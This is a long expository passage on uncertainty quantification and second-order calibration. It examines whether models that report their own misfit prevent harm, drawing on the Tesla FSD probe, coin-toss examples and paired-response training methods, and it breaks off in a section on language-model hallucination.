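# Models That Report Their Own Uncertainty: The Case That They Prevent Unsafe Actions and Unfair Decisions

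## The argument and the terms it uses

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how much to trust a model's outputs. One of its aims is to build a model that reports, with each prediction, how closely it matches the real process behind its training data for inputs of that kind. Several researchers have argued that such reports would prevent harm, because a person or machine that knows where a model fits badly can avoid unsafe actions and unfair decisions by not following it there. The argument covers systems as different as driving software, medical classifiers, loan-approval models and chatbots.

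In one case involving driving software, the warning came late or not at all. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD). In mid-2021 the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, it added a "degradation detection" system as part of the change. This system is meant to recognise when conditions such as glare, fog or dust blind a camera, and to warn the driver to take over. On 18 March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), widened its investigation of the system to about 3.2 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency is studying a failure to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

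NHTSA has reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal and two with injuries, and is examining six more crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA findings that describe crashes in which the system gave no alert until immediately before impact, and others in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated degradation detection, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA must complete the current stage before it can seek a recall.

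A model receives an input X and predicts a response Y. For a car, the input might be the scene in front of it, and the response might be whether a vehicle is in the lane. The *true process*, written p(Y|X), is the real source of those outcomes and determines the probability of each response Y for an input X. The model's prediction, written p̂(Y|X), is its estimate of those probabilities. *Fit* is how close the two are on a given kind of input, and *misfit* is how far apart they are. The notation comes from *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), a machine-learning paper whose closing impact statement contains a one-sentence version of the argument.

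Misfit can arise when there is too little training data, when the model is too simple for the pattern, or when its input lacks relevant information. Glare can cause the last problem by making an empty road and a road with a stopped car look nearly the same to a camera. A model that works from the camera's image must then make nearly the same prediction for both roads, and it will be wrong about at least one.

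### Two sets of coins

Johnson and colleagues use a coin-flip predictor to show why a probability alone is not enough to detect misfit. We can add numbers to their example with two sets of coins. In the first, every coin is fair. In the second, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, but they all look identical. A model predicts a 50% chance of heads for every coin in both sets. If each coin is tossed once, about half the coins in each set will land heads, as the model predicts. Yet 50% is the true probability for the fair coins, but it is off by 40 percentage points for every biased coin.

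Both predictions are *calibrated*, meaning that the outcome happens in a fraction q of the cases to which the model gives probability q. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads eye scans for signs of retinal disease. If the model is calibrated, eight in ten of the patients to whom it gives an 80% chance of disease have it. Calibrated probabilities are useful to a doctor, who would treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, even though neither is likely to have it. But calibration only describes averages, so a model that ignored the scans and gave every patient the clinic's overall disease rate would also be calibrated.

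Johnson and colleagues state this exactly by sorting inputs into groups that the model treats alike. A model is calibrated if, for some such sorting, its prediction equals the average of the true probabilities across the group:

p̂(y|x) = average of p(y|X) over all X in the same group as x

The groups can be arbitrarily coarse. All the biased coins fall into one group, and their average is 50%, so the formula holds.

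The coins also illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is variation in outcomes that remains even for someone who knows the true process exactly. Nobody can reliably predict the next toss of a fair coin, however much they know about the coin. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model having incomplete information about the true process, and more information could reduce it. Someone who learned which kind of biased coin they held would change their estimate from 50% to 90% or 10%. They would still be wrong about one toss in ten, so the biased coins involve both kinds of uncertainty.

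Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, puts figures on the split. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0:

| | Fair coins | Biased coins |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction of heads | 50% | 50% |
| True chance of heads | 50% for every coin | 90% for half, 10% for half |
| Variance of a single toss under the model's prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance that remains for someone who knows the coin (aleatoric) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
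| Variance of the true chance around the prediction (epistemic) | 0 | 0.16 |

*Second-order calibration* adds the information in the bottom row, which a single probability leaves out. A second-order calibrated model is calibrated in the ordinary sense and also correctly reports how much the true probabilities vary among the cases it cannot tell apart. It reports this as the *epistemic variance*, the variance of the true probability around the model's prediction. The model would output 50% and 0 for the fair coins, and 50% and 0.16 for the biased coins. The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, the 40-point error. With more than two possible responses, the model reports a table of variances and covariances with one row and one column for each response. One toss per coin cannot distinguish the two sets, so Johnson and colleagues train the model on two independent responses to each input.

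The epistemic variance describes a group of inputs rather than a single one. It does not show which way a particular coin leans or how the error is spread within the group. Suppose 36% of the coins in a set are fair and the rest are two-headed or two-tailed in equal numbers. The prediction is again 50% and the epistemic variance again 0.16, but now the model is exactly right for the fair coins and off by 50 percentage points for the others. Anyone who worries only about very large errors would want to know which set they had.

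### An objection to the two-way division

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are poor terms to reason with because researchers need more than two concepts. Researchers want to describe how unsure a prediction is, how much that uncertainty would fall with more data, how well predictions match reality, and how scattered the real outcomes are. In practice, they have used the same word for several of these quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" has meant the spread that would remain in a model's predictions after endless training, the spread in the training data, the spread in the evaluation data, and an average over the model's current parameter settings. These can coincide in special cases but generally differ.

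Their replacement starts from a decision and a loss function, which measures how bad each action would be under each outcome. Uncertainty is the loss that a decision-maker expects, given their own beliefs, from the best action available to them. This equals the variance if the loss is squared error, and Shannon entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. Two people with different decisions to make may therefore need different measures of uncertainty. How much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on how the model learns and what data someone collects.

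The objection applies more to loose uses of "epistemic uncertainty" than to epistemic variance, which is one definite quantity. The two approaches also give the same number for the coins under squared error. Bickford Smith and colleagues define a discrepancy, the extra loss from acting on the model's prediction instead of the true distribution. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, predicting 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.25 and predicting 0.9 gives 0.09. The difference is 0.16, the same as the epistemic variance. Another loss function would give a different extra loss, so epistemic variance is the right measure for some decisions and a proxy for others.

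Their criticism still affects how to read the definitions. In "more information could reduce it", the information cannot just be more training data of the same sort. A million more tosses would not help a model that cannot distinguish the biased coins, but measuring each coin's balance might. The reported variance is also an output of the model, so it can be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues insist that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether the model deserves trust, and that someone has to check it against an outside source. Second-order calibration is a claim about the true process, so it needs the same check.

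### Measures that resemble a report of fit

A confidence score is the probability that a model gives to its own answer. The score can be low even when the answer fits perfectly. Johnson and colleagues imagine asking a language model for a fact about digit 5,641 of π. The model may give "That is 7" a low probability because it has not learned the digit, or because it must divide the probability among many true replies, such as "Sure, it's an odd number". Confidence can also be misleadingly high. Rudner and Toner describe a classifier that reads handwritten zip codes and must divide its probability among the ten digits, even when the page shows a squashed bug.

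Average test accuracy is the share of correct answers over a whole test set. A model that has to predict each toss gets 50% right on both the fair coins and the biased ones. Nobody could do better on the fair coins, but someone who knew how the other coins were biased would get 90% of those right. The model's accuracy is the same on both, even though it fits the biased coins much worse. A model can also do badly on a small group of cases without much effect on its average accuracy.

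Detection of unfamiliar inputs is probably the easiest of these to confuse with a report of fit. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) surveys systems that withhold predictions, and distinguishes novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection. Novelty rejection withholds a prediction when an input is far from the training data, as when a medical model gives no answer for patients younger than any it was trained on. Ambiguity rejection withholds a prediction when an input is close to the boundary between two answers. If a model has been trained on thousands of tosses from both sets of coins, neither set is unfamiliar, so novelty rejection withholds nothing. Both sets are at 50%, which is exactly on the boundary, so ambiguity rejection withholds everything. Neither method separates the two sets, but a second-order calibrated model would.

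Novelty detection is still needed alongside second-order calibration, whose guarantees apply only to new inputs from the same source as the training inputs. Rudner and Toner point out that a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory may lose that calibration when conditions change, such as when a self-driving car trained on data from San Francisco encounters snow in Boston. The variance a model reports for such inputs may be as wrong as its prediction.

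### The four premises

A report of poor fit is useful only if something happens as a result. To *abstain* is to give no answer or take no action on an input. To *defer* is to pass the decision to a person or another system. The *fallback* is whatever happens when the model abstains or defers. For example, a doctor reads the scan, the car slows to a stop, or a loan officer reviews the application. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model decides itself. A model that answers for the fair coins and abstains on an equal number of biased ones has a coverage of 50%. Lowering coverage usually reduces errors among the cases the model still decides, and how far to lower it depends on how harmful the errors are and how burdensome the fallback is.

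With these terms the argument needs four premises:

1. Some of the harm that a system causes comes from acting where its fit is poor.
2. The model can identify the inputs where that is so.
3. For those inputs, something better than the model's default answer is available.
4. Whoever receives the report, whether a person or a machine, uses it well.

If all four hold, reporting misfit prevents some harm. Each of them can fail while the others hold.

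The claim about the source of harm covers only some harms because accurate predictions can also lead to harm. A person who bets their savings on a fair coin may lose them even though the predicted 50% chance was exactly right. A model that fits well can also treat people unjustly. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) examines loan approvals for solar panels in rural India, where an applicant's surname is a strong sign of religion and caste. Adding the surname to the model raised its accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the outcome less fair. A report of poor fit would probably not have flagged the surname, since including it improved the predictions.

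Whether a model can identify its own misfit is a hard and largely technical question. Johnson and colleagues note that when data contain only one response per input, it is generally impossible to tell how close a model is to the true process without making assumptions about that process. Rudner and Toner add that developers cannot expose a system to every situation in which it might do badly, so they cannot verify in advance that it will estimate its chances of success correctly. The FSD investigation directly concerns the premise that a model can identify its own misfit, because in some of the crashes degradation detection did not register that the cameras were impaired.

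Whether there is a better alternative depends largely on how much time is available. A loan application can wait a day for a second look. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that human examination suits decisions with long enough time scales, but that at the scale of milliseconds the only options resemble a dead man's switch, which stops the operation in some reasonable manner. Stopping can also be dangerous, as when a car halts in a fast lane in fog.

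The last premise is about the people and machines that receive the warning. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, describes a potential failure to detect the problem and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond". A correct warning half a second before impact is too late. Even an early one may reach a driver who has stopped watching the road, because people become less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) explains. Rudner and Toner think interface design and user training can greatly affect how useful uncertainty estimates are in practice.

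Because the premises form a chain, modest weaknesses in each compound quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a system's harm comes from acting where it fits badly, that the report flags 60% of that harm, that the fallback would prevent 70% of what the report flags, and that recipients act on 80% of the warnings. Reporting then prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 17%, of the total harm. The net benefit is smaller if the fallback causes harm on inputs the model would have handled correctly.

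### From "safe fail" to the 2024 impact statement

The idea predates the present methods, and Varshney and Alemzadeh took it from engineering. They define safety as the minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty arises when they are unknown or only partly known. Ordinary training minimises average error on the available data, which addresses risk but not epistemic uncertainty. One of the remedies they borrow is "safe fail", the principle that a system should remain safe when it fails in its intended operation. Fuses and boiler safety valves work this way.

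The machine-learning counterpart is the reject option. The model reports that it cannot reliably give a prediction and makes none, and typically a human operator then examines the case. This already contains a report, an abstention and a fallback, but Varshney and Alemzadeh lacked a good trigger. The usual trigger is closeness to the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one answer to the other. Distance from the boundary is a fair guide to confidence where training examples are plentiful, because there the boundary runs through the region in which the classes really overlap. Where there are no examples, only the model's built-in assumptions determine the boundary's position, so a case may lie far from it even though the model was trained on no such cases.

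They recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a person. In a project to predict which IBM employees would resign, one such combination was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and had no similar colleagues in the data. Rarity is a sensible warning sign, but it would miss the biased coins, which can be common in the data and still badly fitted. Measuring epistemic variance would catch them, and this is Johnson and colleagues' main addition to the older idea.

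In the same year, Rudner and Toner explained the appeal of this approach by saying that a system that recognises its limits could be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. Calling it harmless is a strong claim because it assumes a good fallback.

The impact statement of Johnson and colleagues is more careful. They propose a general strategy for training a model to report accurately how well it fits an arbitrary process, for each group of inputs that it treats alike. They say the consequences would likely depend on the application. They hope the technique will make it "easier" to build safer and more dependable systems by "ensuring" that a system avoids unsafe actions and unfair decisions when it cannot do its job accurately.

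"Ensuring" is the strongest word in the statement, but it is part of what Johnson and colleagues hope for. They do not estimate how much harm the technique would prevent, and they name no application, fallback or user. They say only that it would be "easier" to use a sensible alternative, so whoever builds the system must still connect the report to one. In the abstract, they go a little further and call it "important" to identify how much a model knows if it is to avoid unsafe actions. That implies that a safe system needs the report, but not that the report is enough. The paper's experiments cover labels for ambiguous images, statements about the digits of π, and a small simulated world in which an agent must get past a frozen lake. Only the lake experiment involves actions, and Johnson and colleagues call it a proof of concept. None of the experiments involves a decision about a person,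 so the paper does not test whether the technique prevents unfair decisions.

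## How a model can measure its own misfit

Reporting misfit can prevent harm only if the model can identify the inputs it fits badly. Ordinary training data has only one response per input, so it cannot reveal misfit without assumptions about the true process. Johnson and colleagues therefore train their model on pairs of independent responses to the same input. Their method has worked well on the few datasets where researchers could check it. But such pairs are unavailable in many applications, and the guarantees hold only on average, over inputs like those in the training data.

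### One response per input

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved the negative result for yes-or-no responses. Suppose a procedure uses training data to give an interval for the true probability of a "yes" at each new input, and the interval must contain that probability for at least 95% of new inputs, whatever the true process is. If no input ever appears twice, the interval must also contain the outcome itself, written as 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. Its average width must then be at least 95 percentage points if the true probability is 50% for every input, and at least 75 points if that probability is 90%. More training data does not lower these minimums.

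Imagine two very large collections of coins in which nobody tosses the same coin twice. Every coin in the first is fair. In the second, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, with no visible difference between them. The records of tosses look alike because about half the coins in each are marked heads. In the second collection, an interval for a coin's chance of heads is right only if it contains the true value, which is either 0 or 1. A procedure that cannot distinguish the collections must give equally wide intervals for the fair coins, even though each has a 50% chance of heads.

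A statistician who assumes how smoothly the true probability changes between similar inputs can pool neighbouring inputs, and the intervals will narrow as data accumulate. But the validity of those intervals depends on the assumption. Barber's result rules out a procedure that stays valid for every process and also becomes precise when the process is smooth.

Another way out is for inputs to repeat. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much repetition it takes. The intervals can shrink towards zero only if the number of distinct inputs that make up most of the data is well below the square of the number of examples. With 10,000 examples drawn evenly from a million possible inputs, 99% of the inputs never appear, but about 50 pairs of examples share an input. Those pairs carry the information. When an input appears exactly twice, with responses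 y₁ and y₂, the estimate that Lee and Barber use for the model's squared error reduces to

(y₁ − p̂) × (y₂ − p̂)

The two responses scatter independently around the true probability, so the scatter averages out of their product and leaves the squared gap between p̂ and the truth. With a single response, we can only square (y − p̂), which keeps the scatter in the result. For a fair coin, that gives 0.25 even when the prediction is perfect.

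Lee and Barber's interval has the same margin at every input, so it assesses the model as a whole but doesn't show where the fit is worst. It also relies on inputs repeating by chance. Photographs, scans and written questions almost never recur exactly, so someone has to deliberately collect a second response to the same input.

### When models agree on a wrong answer

Most measures of epistemic uncertainty use single responses and rely on assumptions. An ensemble consists of models trained separately on the same task, and the spread of their predictions serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian method assigns a prior plausibility to each possible model, updates these plausibilities on the data, and uses the spread of predictions among the models that remain plausible. Both methods measure how much models disagree. If ten networks learn from single tosses of the identical-looking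 biased coins, all ten will predict 50%. Their spread will be close to zero, even though all of them will be off by 40 percentage points on every coin.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains that the models a Bayesian method treats as plausible are guaranteed to converge on the true process as data accumulate, provided that the true process is among the models considered and the computation is feasible. In practice, the first condition is often very difficult or impossible to test. If it fails, more data can make the method more confident in a wrong model.

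Johnson and colleagues produced this failure in a small example where the true probability varied both slowly and rapidly along a single input. Given many samples, an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian method that works with smooth curves) both made confident predictions that missed the true probability near the middle of the range. Evidential deep learning, in which one network outputs a distribution over probabilities, made the opposite error, reporting high uncertainty in a region that it fitted well.

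*Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) discusses earlier work that divides epistemic uncertainty into variance and bias. Variance is the scatter of predictions across training runs, and bias is the gap between their average and the truth. An ensemble's spread reflects only the variance. That earlier work concludes that several highly cited methods are "fundamentally incomplete" because the bias is intractable in practice. Bias is also what matters for the coins, where every training run gives the same wrong answer.

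### Measuring misfit from pairs

Johnson and colleagues collect two responses to each input from the true process, for instance by asking two randomly chosen people to label an image without consulting each other. They then train one model to predict the pair. For a language model, each training example is a question followed by two answers. The model learns to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. They use the usual training loss, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the responses that occurred.

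"Experts Don't Cheat" compares the model to a student who can peek at someone else's answer. A student who already knows the subject gains nothing by peeking. Likewise, if the model's prediction matches the true process, seeing the first response doesn't help it predict the second, because the two are independent given the input. If the model lumps together inputs with different true probabilities, the first response helps it tell which kind of input it has.

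For the fair coins, seeing the first toss leaves the prediction at 50%. For the biased coins, a first toss of heads raises the chance that the coin leans towards heads from 50% to 90%. The chance of heads on the second toss becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Johnson and colleagues turn the size of this change into the epistemic variance:

V = p̂(y) × [p̂(second is y given first is y) − p̂(y)]

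For heads on a biased coin, V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the variance of the true chance of heads in that set. For the fair coins, V = 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.

The formula works because p̂(y) multiplied by the conditional probability is the chance that both responses are y. For a single input with true probability p, that chance is p². A model with calibrated predictions for pairs therefore gives the average of p² over the inputs it treats alike. Subtracting the square of the average p leaves the variance of p. Johnson and colleagues prove that every calibrated predictor of pairs yields a second-order calibrated predictor of single responses, and vice versa. This makes the training problem a familiar one, because ordinary training already tends to make large models calibrated.

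After training, the model needs no more responses from the true process. To assess a possible answer, the user computes its probability twice, once as the first response and once as the second response after an identical first one.

For this purpose, anything both respondents know counts as part of the input, even if the model never receives it. Suppose glare washes out a car's camera image, and two drivers each record what they would do at the same moment on the same road. Both brake if they see a stopped car and drive on if the road is clear. A model that works from the camera image cannot tell these situations apart, but it can learn that one driver's braking predicts the other's, and it would report a high variance. The frozen-lake simulation of Johnson and colleagues is a simple version of this, in which the experts know about a danger that is sometimes missing from the model's input.

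### What the variance guarantees

If a model is calibrated on pairs, its epistemic variance V equals the average squared gap between its prediction and the true probability. This gives a confidence interval, because for any β between 0 and 1, the true probability is more than √(V/β) from the prediction in at most a fraction β of cases.

The interval is so wide that it is useful mainly where the model fits very well. For the biased coins and β = 0.05, the margin is √(0.16/0.05), or about 1.79, which is more than the whole range of possible probabilities. To place the true probability within 10 percentage points for 95% of inputs, the model would have to report a variance of 0.0005 or less, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2 points. The margin is this large because it allows for every way the errors could be spread within the group.

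With many possible responses, as in written text, users may care less about exact probabilities than about avoiding responses that the true process would never give. Johnson and colleagues call such a response a *statistical hallucination*. A false statement about π is one if the training answers are always true, and so is an unsafe action that the experts would always avoid. The measure they use is a ratio:

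C = p̂(y) / p̂(second is y given first is y)

For a calibrated model, C lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 only where the prediction is exact. The share of the model's responses that are statistical hallucinations is at most 1 minus the average C. So if the model withholds every response for which 1 − C is above 5%, at most 5% of the responses it gives will be statistical hallucinations.

For an equal mix of two-headed and two-tailed coins, C for heads is 0.5/1, or 0.5, so the bound is 50%, exactly the share of coins that cannot land heads. For the 90% and 10% coins, C is 0.5/0.82, or 0.61, and the bound is 39%, although all of those coins can land heads. The bound overstates the danger when true probabilities vary for reasons other than a response being impossible. Johnson and colleagues expect this to happen with real text, where a model may have learned the facts but be uncertain about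 the usual style of an answer.

Both guarantees concern how well a model imitates the people who supplied its training answers. If those people share a mistaken belief, the model can fit their answers perfectly and repeat the mistake with C equal to 1.

Real models are never perfectly calibrated on pairs, so Johnson and colleagues add a correction for yes-or-no responses that uses a held-out set of pairs. For each pair they compute (y₁ − p̂) × (y₂ − p̂), the estimate of squared error that Lee and Barber also use, and divide it by the reported variance. If the ratio averages 3, the squared errors are about three times the reported variance, and they widen the intervals to match, with an allowance for sampling error. The corrected intervals are valid for any model and any true process. This does not contradict Barber's theorem, which concerns data with one response per input.

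Very small reported variances would make the ratio extremely large, so the correction sets a minimum for them. In the one-dimensional example, with a million held-out pairs, a moderate minimum gave useful intervals. A minimum that was too low made the intervals too wide to be useful, and one that was too high gave every input the same width, which defeats the purpose of reporting uncertainty separately for each kind of input.

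### The 2024 tests

To test a reported variance, researchers need to know the true process, which is normally hidden. The CIFAR-10H dataset comes close to revealing it because more than 50 people labelled each of its 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and deer. Johnson and colleagues treated the share of people who chose each label as the true probability. They trained models on pairs of labels and compared the reported variance with the actual squared error on 5,000 photographs held out for evaluation.

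They also made a harder version of the task by adding extra classes and scrambling the central pixels of the photographs, so that the models would fit worse. The table gives totals across classes. SNGP is a type of network designed to estimate uncertainty better.

| Method | Reported variance, standard task | True squared error, standard task | Reported variance, harder task | True squared error, harder task |
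|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network, all uncertainty treated as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's true squared error almost tripled on the harder task, but its reported variance did not change. Its ordinary calibration error also stayed at 0.03, so a user could not have told from either figure that the model now fitted much worse. The variances from pairs rose with the error. Training on pairs did not reduce accuracy, since the SNGP network trained this way matched the ensemble's 94.9% accuracy on the original labels.

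The ordinary network underestimated its error on both tasks, by about a quarter on the standard one. Some of the paired models also overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty for them. A good variance estimate still depends on training the pair predictor well.

The other main test asked a small language model, with 19 million parameters, for facts about digits of π. The training answers were randomly chosen true statements, and early digits appeared more often than later ones, so the model learned some digits and not others. Johnson and colleagues then sampled 120 statements from the model for each of the first 3,000 digits and checked them automatically.

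Two of the paper's examples show how C differs from ordinary confidence. The model had learned that digit 236 is an eight, but it gave one way of spelling out the word "eight" a probability of only about 1.8%, because there were many other true replies. That probability hardly changed after the model had seen the same reply as a first response, and C was 1.0. The model had not learned digit 2,506. It gave the reply "That's an even number" a probability of about 2.5%, so a filter based on raw probability would have ranked this guess above the true reply about digit 236. But the guess's probability almost doubled when the reply came second, and C was 0.53.

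Across the samples, the hallucination rate was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. When the team used C to decide which replies to withhold, the hallucination rate was similar to or lower than the rate with several common filters, including raw probability and a method that groups replies with the same meaning. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which cannot happen in a calibrated model, and in rare cases it reached 10,000 or more. These extreme values tended to come from malformed replies unlike anything in the training data, so the researchers also rejected replies whose C was far above 1.

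These experiments are small by current standards, and both use data in which the true process is unusually easy to obtain. They support the claim that pairs can measure misfit where ensembles cannot. The 2024 paper expressed optimism that the method would work as well for large language models that answer open-ended questions, but did not establish this.

### More responses, and repairs to existing models

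The epistemic variance cannot separate the biased coins from the mixed set, in which 36% of the coins are fair and the rest are two-headed or two-tailed. Ahdritz and colleagues remove this limitation by collecting more than two responses per input. Their *higher-order calibration* requires a model to report the full distribution of true probabilities within each group. With k responses to each input, a model can recover the first k moments of that distribution, which are the averages of p, p², p³ and so on. Three tosses are not enough to separate the two sets of coins, because every pattern of three is equally common in both. Four tosses are enough, because exactly two heads come up 4.9% of the time with the biased coins and 13.5% with the mixed set.

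Extra responses are expensive to collect. Ahdritz and colleagues give a procedure that needs no retraining. It sorts inputs into groups, for example by the model's existing predictions, and records how the k responses are distributed in each group. By their formula, for four yes-or-no responses, about 1,300 examples per group are enough to keep the error within 0.1 with 95% probability. For ten possible labels, the number is about 100,000. Fewer might do, but these numbers show why large values of k are hard to reach outside simple tasks.

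In their own test on CIFAR-10H, estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k grew, improving significantly beyond two labels. The images with the highest proportion of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in close crops, which people recognised easily. Those with the highest proportion of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them. A developer could use this distinction to decide which images need a better model.

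Many deployed systems already produce some measure of uncertainty, and their owners may prefer to check it rather than train a new model. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) examines how many pairs this check requires for yes-or-no responses. A system whose outputs can take any value may never report the same average and variance twice, so nobody can average outcomes over cases with identical reports. This is Barber's difficulty, but with reports instead of inputs. Without added structure, more data does not necessarily improve the estimate of the calibration error.

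Ciosek and colleagues solve this by adding a small amount of random noise to the reported average and variance, and deploying the system with the noise included. The noise makes the relation between reports and outcomes smooth enough for simple polynomials to fit. The error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, so a hundred times as many pairs reduces it about tenfold. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

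The fitted polynomials can also correct the system's reports. One predicts how often the first response is "yes" for a given report, which gives a corrected average. Another predicts how often both responses are "yes", and subtracting the square of the first prediction from this gives a corrected variance. In a simulation, Ciosek and colleagues deliberately undertrained an ensemble of 20 networks, so that its reported variance had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true variance. Correction with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

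A simulated clinic shows why variances must be the right size as well as in the right order. All the patients had a predicted risk of around 50%. For some, that was the true risk, and referring them to specialists lost 0.06 on the simulation's scale of benefit. For the others, the true risk was 12% or 88%, and a referral gained about 0.23. With the uncorrected variances, the clinic ranked the patients correctly but underestimated the benefit of referring the second group, so it stopped referring them once it required an expected gain of about 0.06. With corrected variances, it did nearly as well as if it had known the true values.

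Ciosek and colleagues also tested their method on real votes from crowd workers, who had judged the sentiment of messages about the weather. The task was to find messages on which two new workers would disagree. When only 5% of the messages could be audited, their method found 46.4 disagreements per 100 audits, compared with 30.9 for the best first-order method and 49.8 for a method with perfect knowledge. However, the researchers constructed the uncertainty scores so that neither the average nor the variance was informative by itself, which made the task especially hard for simpler methods.

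Hoarau proposes a check that needs only one outcome per input. A model is *epistemically calibrated* if, among inputs that receive the same full set of predictions from an ensemble, the outcome occurs as often as the ensemble predicts on average. This is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose an ensemble's average prediction is 70% for two equally large groups, but its members nearly agree on the first group and differ widely on the second. If the outcome occurs in 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, the model is calibrated in the ordinary sense but fails Hoarau's test. In Hoarau's experiments, methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially on this measure.

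A model can pass the test even if its spread is the wrong size. If every member of an ensemble predicts 50% for the biased coins, the ensemble passes because half the coins land heads, but its spread is 0 and the epistemic variance is 0.16. An ensemble split between predictions of 90% and 10% would also pass on the fair coins. Hoarau's theorem helps explain why. In an epistemically calibrated model, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond what the average provides. A test that uses single outcomes can detect some bad uncertainty estimates, but second-order calibration requires pairs of outcomes.

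### Where the method runs out

Pairs of outcomes for the same case are often unavailable, because a patient either recovers or does not, and a borrower either repays a loan or defaults. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this limit for health outcomes and argue that it is inherent in the task, since single outcomes cannot distinguish a group of ambiguous cases from a mixture of clear ones. Two doctors could each read the same scan, but the model's variance would then measure how well it fits doctors' readings. If doctors tend to make the same mistake, the variance can indicate a perfect fit even when the model is wrong about the patient.

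The method is easier to apply where people already label data in large numbers, or where a small model learns to imitate a larger one that can answer the same question repeatedly. Even there, collecting two labels per input halves the number of inputs a fixed labelling budget can cover. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open the best balance between more labels and more inputs.

The two responses must also be independent. If the second annotator copies the first, every coin appears to be two-headed or two-tailed, and the model will report a variance of 0.25 even for fair coins, causing needless warnings. Underestimating the variance is more dangerous because it can hide misfit. This will happen if staff discard pairs that agree because they seem uninformative.

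Even with good pairs, the guarantees apply only to groups of inputs. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of fair and biased coins, and the model cannot tell them apart. It reports a variance of 0.08 for every coin, which is the correct average, but the squared error is 0 for each fair coin and 0.16 for each biased one.

This becomes a problem when someone selects inputs using information that the model lacks. The theorems of Johnson and colleagues still hold if a system chooses when to answer, but only if it bases that choice on the model's own outputs. If a gambler can recognise the biased coins and asks the model only about those, the average squared error is 0.16, twice what the model reports. A doctor who consults a model only about scans that look odd could also get larger errors than the model reports.

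A change in the source of the inputs has the same effect, even if no one intends it. If the supplier of the coins starts sending only biased ones, the model will continue to report 0.08. A detector of novel inputs won't catch the change, because no individual coin is unfamiliar. When inputs really are unfamiliar, the model's report can be badly wrong, as the enormous values of C for malformed statements about π show. Ahdritz and colleagues list detecting such inputs as an unsolved problem.

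Fresh pairs from the new source can restore the guarantee for yes-or-no responses, because Johnson and colleagues' correction does not depend on how well the model was calibrated before. With the biased coins, the new pairs would show that squared errors were twice as large as reported, and the intervals would widen. But someone first has to notice that the inputs may have changed, and collecting new pairs takes time, during which the old variances offer no guarantee.

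## What language models report about what they do not know

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of human writing. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly.

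In pretraining, the true process is people writing text, so a model that fits it perfectly repeats their mistakes as often as they make them. The model's epistemic variance is then zero, so readers cannot use it to detect these mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that large training collections often contain many factual errors and that language models reproduce some of them.

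Hallucination usually means a model's plausible false statements, but some definitions, such as Johnson and colleagues' definition of statistical hallucination, do not depend on whether a statement is true. *Innovation* (2026) describes a similar framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a false sentence in Wikipedia counts as a fact for a model trained on Wikipedia.

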